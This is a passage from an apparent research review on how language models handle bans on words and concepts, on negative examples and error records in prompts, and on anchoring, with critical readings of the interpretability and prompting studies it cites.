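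The analysis drops outputs that broke the ban. The prohibited condition has 375 outputs, compared with 408 in the absent condition. Even if all 33 missing outputs had named the concept, the share naming it would have been about 8%, slightly below the 10% in the absent condition. The ban therefore didn't increase how often the concept was named overall, even allowing for the dropped outputs.

The ban might still have drawn models towards related subjects. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. Ramnauth and Scassellati scored how close each output was in meaning to the concept. Outputs under the ban scored 0.012 higher than matched outputs from prompts that left the concept out, while asking for the concept raised the score by 0.120.

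The cause of this small drift is unclear. Outputs under the unrelated ban were even closer to the original concept than outputs under a ban on the concept itself (0.299 against 0.284 on average), so the drift may have little to do with which concept the prompt forbids. But some outputs in the absent and unrelated conditions named the concept outright, which would have raised their scores. Removing those outputs as well might reveal a larger drift under the direct ban.

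### Distracting text

Mann and colleagues built ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts, to study distracting text as a counterpart of mental load. One prompt about farm animals forbids the word "sheep" and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs.

The distractors were up to 1,024 tokens long and came in three kinds: text related to the topic, grammatical filler with little content, and restatements of the surrounding text. The nine open models ranged from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, the same OpenAI model as in the Taboo study. Five of them (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Bloom and GPT-NeoX) were trained only to continue text. These models treat "do not mention sheep" more as text to continue than as an order, and a document that has just mentioned sheep may well mention them again.

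Mann and colleagues report that related text caused the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest, but this pattern did not hold in every model. Summed over all distractor lengths, rebound was largest with related text in five of the nine models. In Bloom, repetition and related text produced almost the same total, and in Qwen3-14B filler produced the most.

These totals use the same baseline as the rebound curves, the prompt with the longest distractors, so they can't show whether the ban backfires either. Mann and colleagues define a second score that could show this, because it compares prompts of the same length with and without the ban, but they report no values for it.

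The paper's main measure can show how the influence of the opening sentences changes as more text follows. The paper's summary says that longer distractors intensify the rebound, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. In every combination of model and distractor that showed any rebound, the rebound had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractor lengths. If distracting text corresponds to mental load, Wegner's theory predicts that the forbidden word becomes more likely as the text gets longer. A simpler explanation is that a recently mentioned word is more likely to appear again, and that this effect fades with distance.

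GPT-OSS-20B was the exception. It showed almost no rebound for any kind of distractor, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that the word was less likely soon after the ban than long after it, as we would expect from a ban that works and then wears off. Mann and colleagues suggest that the model's training on synthetic data or its architecture might explain the difference. Size alone doesn't explain it, because GPT-NeoX-20B is about as large and had one of the strongest rebounds.

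### Newer models and many rules at once

Few experiments have tested named-word bans on leading models from 2026, and none compared prompts that omit the word, mention it without banning it, and forbid it. Candussio and colleagues, for instance, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro describe ten Taboo cards, but reported only how well other models guessed the answers.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the broadest test. It covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though developers have since released stronger ones. The models had to write short texts that each followed one to twelve rules, and software checked every rule. One of the 36 kinds of rule forbade a particular word.

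On average, the models followed the forbidden-word rule 98% of the time when it was the only rule and 87.4% of the time when there were at least eight. Across all kinds of rules, the success rate fell from about 71% with one rule to 41% with eight. Adding rules reduced compliance with the word ban less than it did for almost any other rule. A long list of competing demands is arguably closer to mental load than distracting text is.

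Vasileva did not measure how often the words would have appeared without the ban, so the results can't rule out that the ban made them more common. Scoring errors may also account for some of the violations. When a model did not mark its final answer correctly, the software checked the whole response, including any reasoning. A model that restated the rule before starting would fail for repeating the forbidden word. Vasileva found errors of this kind with a related rule that forbade a letter, where some models broke the rule by announcing it.

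Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured a baseline, though for a punctuation mark rather than a word. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote essays on everyday topics, and Freeburg counted the em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of AI writing. Freeburg then told four of the models with higher rates not to use them. The rate per 1,000 words fell from 10.62 to 3.86 in GPT-4.1 and from 6.95 to 1.57 in DeepSeek V3, both older models.

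As in Rana's top band, the ban greatly reduced a strong habit without removing it. GPT-4.1 still used slightly more em dashes than a sample of published human essays, which averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words. However, this is an easier test than a ban that must include the forbidden word, because an instruction can say "em dash" without containing the character, so the model has no example to copy.

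## Measurements inside the model while it obeys or breaks a ban

A model that outputs "Paris" despite a ban may have failed to retain the "do not", or it may have encoded the ban but been primed to output the word anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, so several researchers have measured what happens inside models while a ban is in force, mostly in open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

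These models process text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, and every layer adds to it in two steps. Attention heads first add information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network processes the updated list and adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

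### Where obeyed and broken bans part

The logit lens applies the model's final conversion, from internal numbers to word probabilities, to a middle layer. This shows which word the model would choose if it stopped there. Rana used it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27. The forbidden word's probability stays near zero through most of the model. It is similar for obeyed and broken bans until layer 22, and the two cases separate between layers 22 and 27.

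Part of that separation has little to do with the ban, because bans fail mostly on words that the model was likely to say anyway. Even without a ban, the word's probability would have climbed higher in the late layers on the prompts where the ban failed. In the first version of the paper, the word's average probability without a ban was 0.71 on those prompts and 0.30 on the prompts where the ban worked. With the ban, the averages were 0.66 and 0.08.

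Rana then used attribution, which divides a change in the word's probability among the model's components. The late feed-forward networks raise the forbidden word's probability, while attention often lowers it. In the first version's figures for the last layer, the feed-forward network added 0.39 to the probability in failures and 0.10 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.13 in failures and 0.05 in successes, so its larger reduction in failures was still too small to offset the feed-forward network's increase.

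The late feed-forward networks also help to produce "Paris" when nothing forbids it, so a strong push from them may only reflect the word's high baseline probability. The push therefore doesn't establish that these networks cause the violations. Measuring it as a change in probability also exaggerates the contrast, because the same increase in a word's internal score can take it from 50% to 73%, or from 1% to just under 3%.

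Activation patching gives more direct evidence about causes. Researchers replace some of the activity in one run of the model with activity from another and see whether the output changes. Rana inserted activity from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. In the first version of the paper, Rana averaged the results over prompts with a high baseline, found that patching layers 24 to 27 raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.07, and attributed violations to the late layers. The current version separates successes from failures and shows that late patches move the outcome in opposite directions in the two groups, so the earlier average did not describe either group.

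Patching activations near the end of the model also can't show which earlier step determined the answer. There, the activations at the final position already contain most of the answer, so replacing them largely swaps one run's answer for the other's.

### A sign of priming that successes shared

An attention weight measures how much a head draws on each earlier position. Rana compared the attention to the forbidden word in the instruction with the attention to "do not". The first version classed a failure as priming if the word received more attention than "do not", or if the ban had raised the word's probability. This rule classed 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) as priming, and Rana concluded that naming the word was the main danger.

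That figure means little without knowing how many *obeyed* bans meet the same rule. Rana reran the analysis and counted both.

| Sign | Broken bans | Obeyed bans |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the word than to "do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| The ban raised the word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Either of these (the first version's rule) | 94.1% | 94.4% |

Models give more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" slightly more often when the ban works, so this sign of priming can't explain why bans fail. The first version's averages had already suggested this. On high-baseline prompts, the forbidden word received 20.5% of the attention to the instruction in failures and 20.0% in successes, while "do not" received about 14% in both, so a typical success would also have counted as priming. This isn't surprising, since a model can hardly avoid a word without processing which word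 it is.

The second sign still holds after the correction, since a ban that raises the word's probability is about twice as common among failures as among successes. But the 27% is not the share of failures that the ban caused, because a model would probably have said the word anyway if its probability rose only from 90% to 92%. The figure also excludes any priming that the "do not" outweighed, which Rana couldn't detect without a neutral mention for comparison. The data support backfire in roughly a quarter of failures, but priming's role in the rest is unknown.

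### How much of the forbidden concept remains

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a text involves a concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes on pairs of sentences, such as one about a polar bear near an ice shelf and one about a seal beside a frozen shoreline. They then applied the probes to Llama-3.1-8B under their different prompts. A score near 1 means the probe detects the concept. The scores below come from the positions of words associated with the concept.

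| Layer | Absent | Prohibited | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The probe can clearly still detect the forbidden concept, but much of this is unavoidable because the words "white bear" are in the prompt. The probe detects them at layer 0, before the model has done any processing. From the middle layers on, asking for the concept leaves a somewhat stronger trace than banning it. If forbidding a concept made it more active than any other mention would, the ban should leave the stronger trace.

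The early layers contain exceptions. At the last position of the text, the layer 3 scores were 0.67 for the ban, 0.37 for the request and 0.39 for the prompt that left the concept out. The wording of the prompts may explain this, because early layers mostly reflect nearby words and the ban ("Do not mention white bear") ends with the concept, while the request ("Include white bear in the description") does not. In later layers, the score at the last position fell after a ban but stayed high after a request. The model chooses its next word from that position, so this drop probably matters more than the high scores elsewhere.

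A forbidden concept leaves a trace even when the ban doesn't name it. Ramnauth and Scassellati also forbade concepts by description, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Averaged over layers, Llama's scores were 0.14 with no mention, 0.55 under the indirect ban and 0.77 after a request. The three conditions ranked in the same order for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. This result is expected, since a good description of a polar bear ought to evoke the concept.

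A related experiment asked models to keep a word out of their internal activity rather than out of their answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's internal representation was weaker when models were told not to think about it, but in most models it was still stronger than the representations of other, unrelated words. It faded by the final layer in Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent model tested, but persisted through that layer in the Claude 3 models.

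Lindsey did not test a prompt that left the word out. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* added this condition and found that "don't think" barely differed from no mention. In one measure, a tool turned the model's internal numbers into written descriptions, and a second model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word. The average scores were 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for no mention. A cruder measure, based on the direction of the internal activity, gave the same order, but the differences were within the range of readings for unrelated words. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* extended the test to 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Under "don't think", the word's trace was near the level of unrelated words and often slightly above it. The gap between "think" and "don't think" showed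 no clear trend with model size.

These traces look much fainter than the ones Ramnauth and Scassellati found, partly because the measurements were taken in different places. The copying experiments measured activity only while the model wrote its response, and a sentence about a sunset is unlikely to involve aquariums. The probe scores in the table come from words tied to the concept itself.

The Gemma experiment also produced a few cases of overextended avoidance. In four of 2,500 trials, the sentence to be copied contained the word that the model had been told not to think about, and the model rewrote the sentence even though it had not been forbidden to write the word. For example, when told not to think about bread, it changed "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

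### Whether the trace does any harm

Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may have to represent a forbidden concept to check that it is avoiding it. On this view, a readable trace of the concept is part of how the model obeys. The trace could also cause leaks or have no effect. They can't distinguish among these possibilities with their probes, and they say the trace's causal role remains to be tested.

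A concept can be active inside a model without appearing in the output. Researchers at Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude has internal patterns linked to particular words, and that these can become active without Claude saying the word. In Llama too, the banned concept could be read inside the model even when the answer never named it.

The Taboo experiment offers a hint that representing a forbidden word helps a model avoid it. Candussio and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B followed the rules more often when the forbidden words were listed in the prompt than when they steered the model away from those words internally. To steer it, they found a feature for each forbidden word, which is a direction in the model's activity associated with that word. They then pushed the activity away from the average of these features while the model wrote, without telling it which words to avoid.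 The steered model followed the rules 55.7% of the time, compared with 34.0% with no intervention and 91.2% with the words listed in the prompt.

This comparison is uneven because the steering was crude. It acted on a single layer and combined all of a card's forbidden words into one direction. A better test would keep the ban in the prompt and remove the concept's trace from the model's later activity. Violations should fall if the trace causes them, and rise if the model uses the trace to recognize what to avoid.

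### Heads that copy and heads that suppress copying

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, are a well-known route by which a word in the prompt can prime the same word in a language model's answer. They continue repeated patterns. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains that if the current token appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it then and makes that token more likely now. This mechanism requires only a repeated pattern, which can include a forbidden word.

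Other heads work against copying. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head known as L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) summarizes the mechanism in three stages:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. The suppressing head attends to that earlier appearance.
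3. The head lowers the word's probability.

Mann and colleagues describe the attention head L10H7 as lowering the probability of forbidden words, but the mechanism requires no prohibition. After "the cat chased the", for example, a model might give "cat" a high probability, and a head of this kind would lower it. One proposed purpose is to keep the model from becoming overconfident in copied words. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) proposes that such heads suppress copying in general, so they would also make the model less likely to repeat a true statement from the prompt.

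Copying may develop before suppression during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked a 160-million-parameter model on a task that required it to choose between names. The copying heads had a measurable harmful effect from training step 1,800, but the suppressing heads began to help reliably only at step 6,000. Results from a model this small are weak evidence of how well current models balance copying and suppression.

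Mann and colleagues disabled each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in turn to find which ones matter under a ban. About 27% of heads made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had almost no effect. Most effects were tiny, and 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. The largest effects changed the word's score by up to 4 logits, which multiplies or divides its odds by about 55.

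The amplifying heads could be ordinary copying heads. To show that they respond specifically to prohibition, Mann and colleagues would need to disable the same heads on prompts that mention the word without forbidding it, and they report no such test. Their method can also miss important heads, because disabling one head may have little effect if another compensates. For example, McDougall and colleagues found that when they disabled L10H7, a suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, a second suppressing head, L11H10, often compensated.

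Ramnauth and Scassellati compared attention under a ban with attention under a request. On average, the words for the concept received slightly less attention under the ban, about 1.0% against 1.2%. But some heads in layers 8 to 15 attended to them more under the ban, and the largest increase was 6.8 percentage points, in head 4 of layer 14. That head also attended to the concept more under a direct ban than under a ban on something unrelated. This second comparison rests on only seven matched cases, and its *p* value of 0.0057 is weak evidence because the model has about 1,000 heads, so chance alone would give five or six results that strong. Attention weights also don't show whether a head that attends to a forbidden word is copying it or suppressing it.

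### Disagreement about the layers

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the correct answer only 45% to 58% of the time, compared with more than 90% on the versions without negation. Adding the negation still shifted their preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, so the "not" did have an effect, but something else often outweighed it.

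Zhou and colleagues traced the problem partly to attention heads in the middle and later layers that promote words associated with the negated phrase, such as "bird" after "fly". When they stopped these layers from attending to most of the earlier text, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%, although they chose the best cutoff for each model after seeing the results.

They also examined how Llama-3.1-8B processes negation. Early layers carry "not" to the phrase it negates, and attention around layer 14 then promotes alternatives, so that "not gas" leads to "solid". In more than 80% of examples, at least one of the layers they examined promoted a word related to the negated meaning. The model directly suppressed the original concept in just over 30%. These examples were statements, not bans, and "do not say Paris" has no natural opposite as "not gas" does. If bans rely on the same process,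 they may be harder to obey when no alternative is obvious.

The studies point to different parts of the model:

| Study | Model | Method | Layers that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rana | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 28 layers | Logit lens, attribution, patching | 22–27 |
| Mann and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 32 layers | Disabling single heads | Suppression strongest at 8–13, amplification at 12–17, little after 20 |
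| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Blocking attention | 14 helps, 17 hurts, later ones matter little |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Probes at the last position, attention weights | 1–4 for the probes, 8–15 for attention |

The three Llama studies are fairly consistent. Two of them find heads that promote the unwanted word at around the same depth, though nobody has shown that these are the same heads. Rana's result is the exception, since the last fifth of the model accounts for most of the effect in Qwen but very little of it in Llama.

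The results may differ only because the models and tasks do, but the tools also detect different events. Attention in the middle layers can bring the forbidden word, or an alternative to it, to the final position well before the logit lens shows any change, because the lens detects information only once it takes the form of a likely next word. Late feed-forward networks could then turn a choice made earlier into a high probability. If so, the outcome becomes visible in Rana's layers 22 to 27, but the ban and the forbidden word may start competing in earlier layers. Disabling Qwen's middle-layer heads one at a time on Rana's prompts would test this.

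## Prompt experiments that show bad outputs as examples

A prompt can also show a model what to avoid by including a whole bad output, such as a rejected email or failed code. Language models learn a task from the examples in a prompt and produce more of the same, so a bad output leads them to copy its format, style and content. The label "wrong" has to make the model avoid what it would otherwise copy, ideally only the part that was wrong.

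### One bad email shown four ways

Suppose a shop wants a model to write to customers whose parcels are late. It has an old reply that it dislikes: "Dear Valued Customer, we apologize for any inconvenience. Your order is running late. Your satisfaction is our top priority." The fault is that the reply never says when the parcel will arrive. The shop could put this email in the prompt in four ways:

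1. With no label, the email looks like a template, and the model will probably write another one like it.
2. With the label "bad example", the model has to guess what was bad. It might drop the apology, which the shop wanted to keep, and still leave out the date.
3. With a label and a reason ("bad because it gives no delivery date"), the model knows what to change. People copied flaws from a sample design less when the instructions identified the flaws.
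4. Beside a corrected version that adds "It should arrive on Thursday," the model can see the change for itself. It might also copy "Thursday" into a reply about a parcel due on Monday.

Testing these predictions properly would also require a prompt without the email and a prompt with only the corrected version, because the corrected version alone might account for any improvement. The experiments below make some of these comparisons, but mostly on math, code and puzzles, where software can check the answers, so they are weaker evidence about tone or style.

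### Errors with no label

Models can imitate an example even when it contains no mistake. For *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) wrote correct but unusual solutions to five coding problems. One problem had only six possible inputs, and the unusual solution listed the answer to each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally solved this problem by counting misplaced letters, but it copied the list exactly after seeing it. When the sample solution appeared as Claude's own reply in five earlier turns, Claude wrote the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the five problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, still wrote 50 different programs for each problem after a user suggested the sample solution.

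Imitating a wrong sample lowers accuracy. On 43 puzzles about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's earlier reply. But both prompts presented the wrong answer as correct, with words such as "I think the correct answer is". Some of the drop may therefore come from deference to the user, which would not happen if a shop's prompt labeled an email "bad".

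Nam and colleagues also inserted wrong answers into conversations with seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each four-choice science question, they picked a wrong option at random and repeated it as the model's earlier reply. If the insertion had no influence, about a third of the model's own mistakes would match it by chance. After two repetitions, 45% to 87% of the mistakes matched, depending on the model, and after ten, 75% to 99% matched.

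Errors can also spread without the model copying a particular wrong answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the right answer kept changing. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then checked turn 100. They counted that turn as correct if the model properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error carried forward in the total would not by itself make the turn count as wrong.

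Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Larger models were better at handling a long history, but not one full of mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy still fell as errors accumulated.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

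Something similar happens in code. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, from 2023, found that a model with 2 billion parameters made a given type of error 7 to 200 times more often when the code it was continuing already contained that type. This is a correlation, though, and the model may repeat errors for reasons other than imitation. For example, if a file lacks an import, both the existing code and the model's code may use an undefined name. Many errors also appeared when the existing code had none.

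### What the label adds

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of labelling an example as wrong, in *Contextual Drag*. They gave reasoning models a problem either alone or with a wrong draft solution by a capable open model. In one prompt, they asked the model to check the draft, give a verdict and then solve the problem. In another, they stated repeatedly, in capital letters, that the draft's final answer was incorrect, and told the model not to copy it. The percentages below are average accuracies for six open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

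| Task | No draft | Wrong draft, no label | Wrong draft labeled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest math (four sets) | 57% | 40% | 42% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55% | 33% | 47% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 64% | 32% | 69% |
| Reasoning about code (CRUXEval) | 69% | 51% | 59% |
| Game of 24 | 78% | 46% | 65% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasize that the label doesn't solve the problem. Accuracy with a labeled draft was lower than with no draft in 42 of the 48 combinations of model and task, but it was higher than with an unlabeled draft in 39. The main exception to this improvement was GPT-OSS-120B, which did worse with the label on all four sets of contest math. On one of them, its accuracy was 66% with no draft, 44% with an unlabeled draft and 25% with a labeled one.

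On general knowledge questions, a wrong draft labeled as wrong led to better results than no draft. One likely reason is that the questions are multiple choice, so the label rules out one of four options. The science questions also have four options, but there, ruling one out didn't make up for the harm of showing the wrong draft.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Software can compare the structure of two attempts by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. After seeing a wrong attempt, models produced attempts that were closer to it in structure than the ones they produced without seeing it, even when the prompt labeled it incorrect. The models seem to have reused parts of the approach while trying to avoid the answer.

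The baseline is imperfect because the prompt with no draft was a short request to think step by step, whereas the other prompts were long and included a request for a check. Long instructions alone probably don't explain the drop, since correct drafts usually raised accuracy in prompts of the same kind. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a correct draft also gives away the answer. The unlabeled prompt isn't neutral either, since it includes a warning that the draft may contain a fatal mistake.

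Scores fell much less for stronger models. With one or two unlabeled wrong drafts, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 7.5 percentage points on contest math, and sometimes nothing. Cheng and colleagues did not test the label on these models, and all three now have successors. The large losses in the table therefore do not reliably predict how a leading model of late 2026 would handle a bad example.

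These results seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from earlier errors in a running total, but the tasks differ. A model can update a total without studying how it made its previous mistakes, whereas these prompts included an instruction to work through the wrong draft. A "do not write like this" example also gives the model a bad output to study, so it is closer to these prompts than to the running total.

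### Reasons, corrections and failures kept out of sight

Researchers were adding explanations and corrections to wrong examples well before these experiments. Super-NaturalInstructions, a 2022 collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, includes wrong examples with explanations of their errors. In 2023, Chia and colleagues introduced contrastive chain-of-thought, which places a faulty line of reasoning beside a correct one, and reported that it worked better than correct reasoning alone. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had models make mistakes, explain them and turn the explanations into general principles. They included the principles in the final prompt and left out the mistakes.

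*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model. The first prompt showed two correct solutions to similar questions. The second, a contrastive prompt, replaced one of them with a wrong solution and told the model to avoid its mistakes. The contrastive prompt did worse on four of seven sets of questions, by at most about four points, and equally well on the other three.

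It isn't clear that the wrong solution made the results worse, because the contrastive prompt also had one fewer correct solution. It's also unclear whether an extra correct solution would have helped, since the model did better with no examples than with two similar correct ones on four of the seven sets. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that changing the question in an example could lower accuracy substantially, even when the answer was still correct. To isolate the effect of a marked mistake, an experiment would have to keep the correct example the same and add the wrong one beside it.

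Liang and colleagues proposed a way to use a model's failures without showing them in the prompt. To identify where the model is weak, their method finds a question similar to each new one that the model previously got wrong. It then looks for a correctly solved question that resembles the failure and puts it in the prompt with another correct example. This beat two randomly chosen correct examples on six of the seven sets, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. The gain is small, but the method carries no risk that the model will copy the failure.

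Other methods keep the mistake out of the final prompt. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) has a model compare a right and a wrong answer and write a general rule of under 32 words that begins with "Avoid" or "Do not". *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (2025) puts wrong examples in a separate prompt and uses the scores from that prompt to push the model's answer away from those examples. The shop could use the first method by replacing the bad email with "Do not leave out the delivery date."

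Some recent methods still show the model bad outputs but add context. *LC-ICL* (2026), which extracts information from text, combines correct examples with wrong ones labeled by type of error. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. It first records the model's unaided answer, then finds past cases in which the model gave a similar answer by mistake, and shows each mistake beside the right answer. Choosing mistakes that resemble the model's unaided answer makes sense if whole examples behave like bans on single words, which had the largest effect on words the model was already likely to use.

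None of this separates the effect of explaining why an example is wrong from the effect of labeling it wrong. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) comes fairly close. It compares correct examples, wrong examples with reasons, and a mixture of right and wrong examples, on a task that asks for statements that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. But it has no prompt that shows wrong examples alone without reasons, so the effect of the reasons can't be isolated.

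### Failed attempts in an agent's record

An AI agent works through a task in steps, and its software usually shows the model a record of earlier actions and their results before the model chooses the next action. A failed action followed by an error message is in effect a labeled negative example, and the message often includes the reason for the failure.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on simulated office work such as looking up contacts and scheduling events. Gumaan followed a faulty command in the record with an error message, a neutral acknowledgment or a false report of success. As in the separate paper on games, most of the rise in the command's probability (83%) came simply from its presence in the record. Only the smallest model was less likely to repeat the command after an error message than after a report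 of success. That comparison is slightly unfair, since a model has no reason to repeat a successful command either.

This experiment also varied the reason given. In two models with at most half a billion parameters, cutting the error message to just a category name or adding a hint about how to write the command correctly made no measurable difference. Larger models may well make better use of a reason, as suggested by the benefit from labels in Cheng and colleagues' results.

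Gumaan then let one of the small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 tasks.

| What the record kept after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The command and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed commands | 58% | 24% |
| A description of the failure without the command | 33% | 16% |
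| Nothing | 33% | 80% |

Deleting the failure clearly led to the most repetition. The model always picked its most likely action, so it made the same mistake again when the software restored the earlier record. An agent that chooses with some randomness would be more likely to try something else. With only 24 tasks, the other differences in repetition are too uncertain to rank. The instruction not to repeat commands increased the number of tasks solved, though Gumaan doesn't know why.

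Recording a failure made repetition more likely in the first experiment and less likely in the second. The baseline probability may explain the difference, as it did in the games. None of the models would have chosen the commands that Gumaan wrote for the first experiment, whereas the failed command in the second was the model's own first choice. Most failures in a real agent's history come from its own choices, which is a reason to keep some record of them.

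Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* for clearing failed attempts from the record before each retry. One coding agent solved 76.1% of problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three, and Yang attributes the gap to the failed attempts left in the record. But the problems that remain after one failure tend to be the harder ones, which would also lower the success rate of retries. Yang's data include two agents that started afresh each time, and the same calculation overestimates their success by even more. The gap is therefore weak evidence that leaving failed attempts in the record does harm.

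There is better evidence that a model can get worse by building on its own attempts. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its previous solution, its accuracy gradually declined. Accuracy rose when the model instead wrote independent solutions and took the most common answer. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept a running total correct for longer when they could see only the most recent turns. They also reviewed failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% involved something like repeated earlier mistakes. This estimate is rough because it includes failures, such as inefficient plans, that can have other causes.

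Failures may be worth keeping visible because an agent can't avoid a dead end it doesn't know about, and an error message may contain the only clue to the right action. Agents with memories of past attempts often perform better. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested several kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. On the household tasks, an agent using Llama-4-Scout succeeded 29% of the time without memory, 42% with stored records of earlier attempts and 47% with Reflexion, in which the agent writes reflections on its attempts. Both methods beat the agent without memory for all three models and all three kinds of task, though once by only 0.3 points. ExpeL, which also stores lessons from experience, cut Llama's success on household tasks to 7%.

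Much of this benefit could come from remembered successes, because the memories contained both successes and failures. The best overall results in the study came from a method that keeps full records but writes temporary advice for each new task. When it draws on failures, it turns them into guidance on what to avoid and, if possible, contrasts them with a success. To test whether seeing failures helps, researchers could give two agents the same remembered successes and add the failures to only one agent's record.

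## Prompt experiments on numbers and options the prompt mentions

Most experiments on banned words lack a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. Research on anchoring has many prompts of this kind, but they mention numbers instead of words. Anchoring is the tendency of an answer to shift toward a number that happened to come up earlier. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that 25% of African countries were in the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

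### How researchers measure anchoring in models

A full test asks a model the same question with a high number, with a low number and with no number. The gap between the high and low versions shows how closely the answers follow the number, and the version with no number shows whether both anchors moved the answer or only one did. Psychologists express the gap as an anchoring index:

*A* = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

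An index of 0 means the number made no difference, and an index of 1 means answers moved as far as the number did. Tversky and Kahneman's figures give (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 questions, they first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway), then asked for its own figure. For the other 40, they put an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before the question and compared the answers with those to the question alone. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and large, meaning an index above 0.4 for the higher-or-lower questions or an average change of more than 20% for the irrelevant numbers.

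| Model | Anchored after "higher or lower?" | Anchored after an irrelevant number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The first column may overstate the effect of merely mentioning a number. A model that has just answered "higher" has to give a figure above 2,500 to stay consistent, and it could reasonably treat the number as a hint. The measure in the second column ignores direction. It counts an answer as anchored even if the answer moved away from the slot machine's number, so these figures show that stray numbers change answers, but not that answers move toward those numbers.

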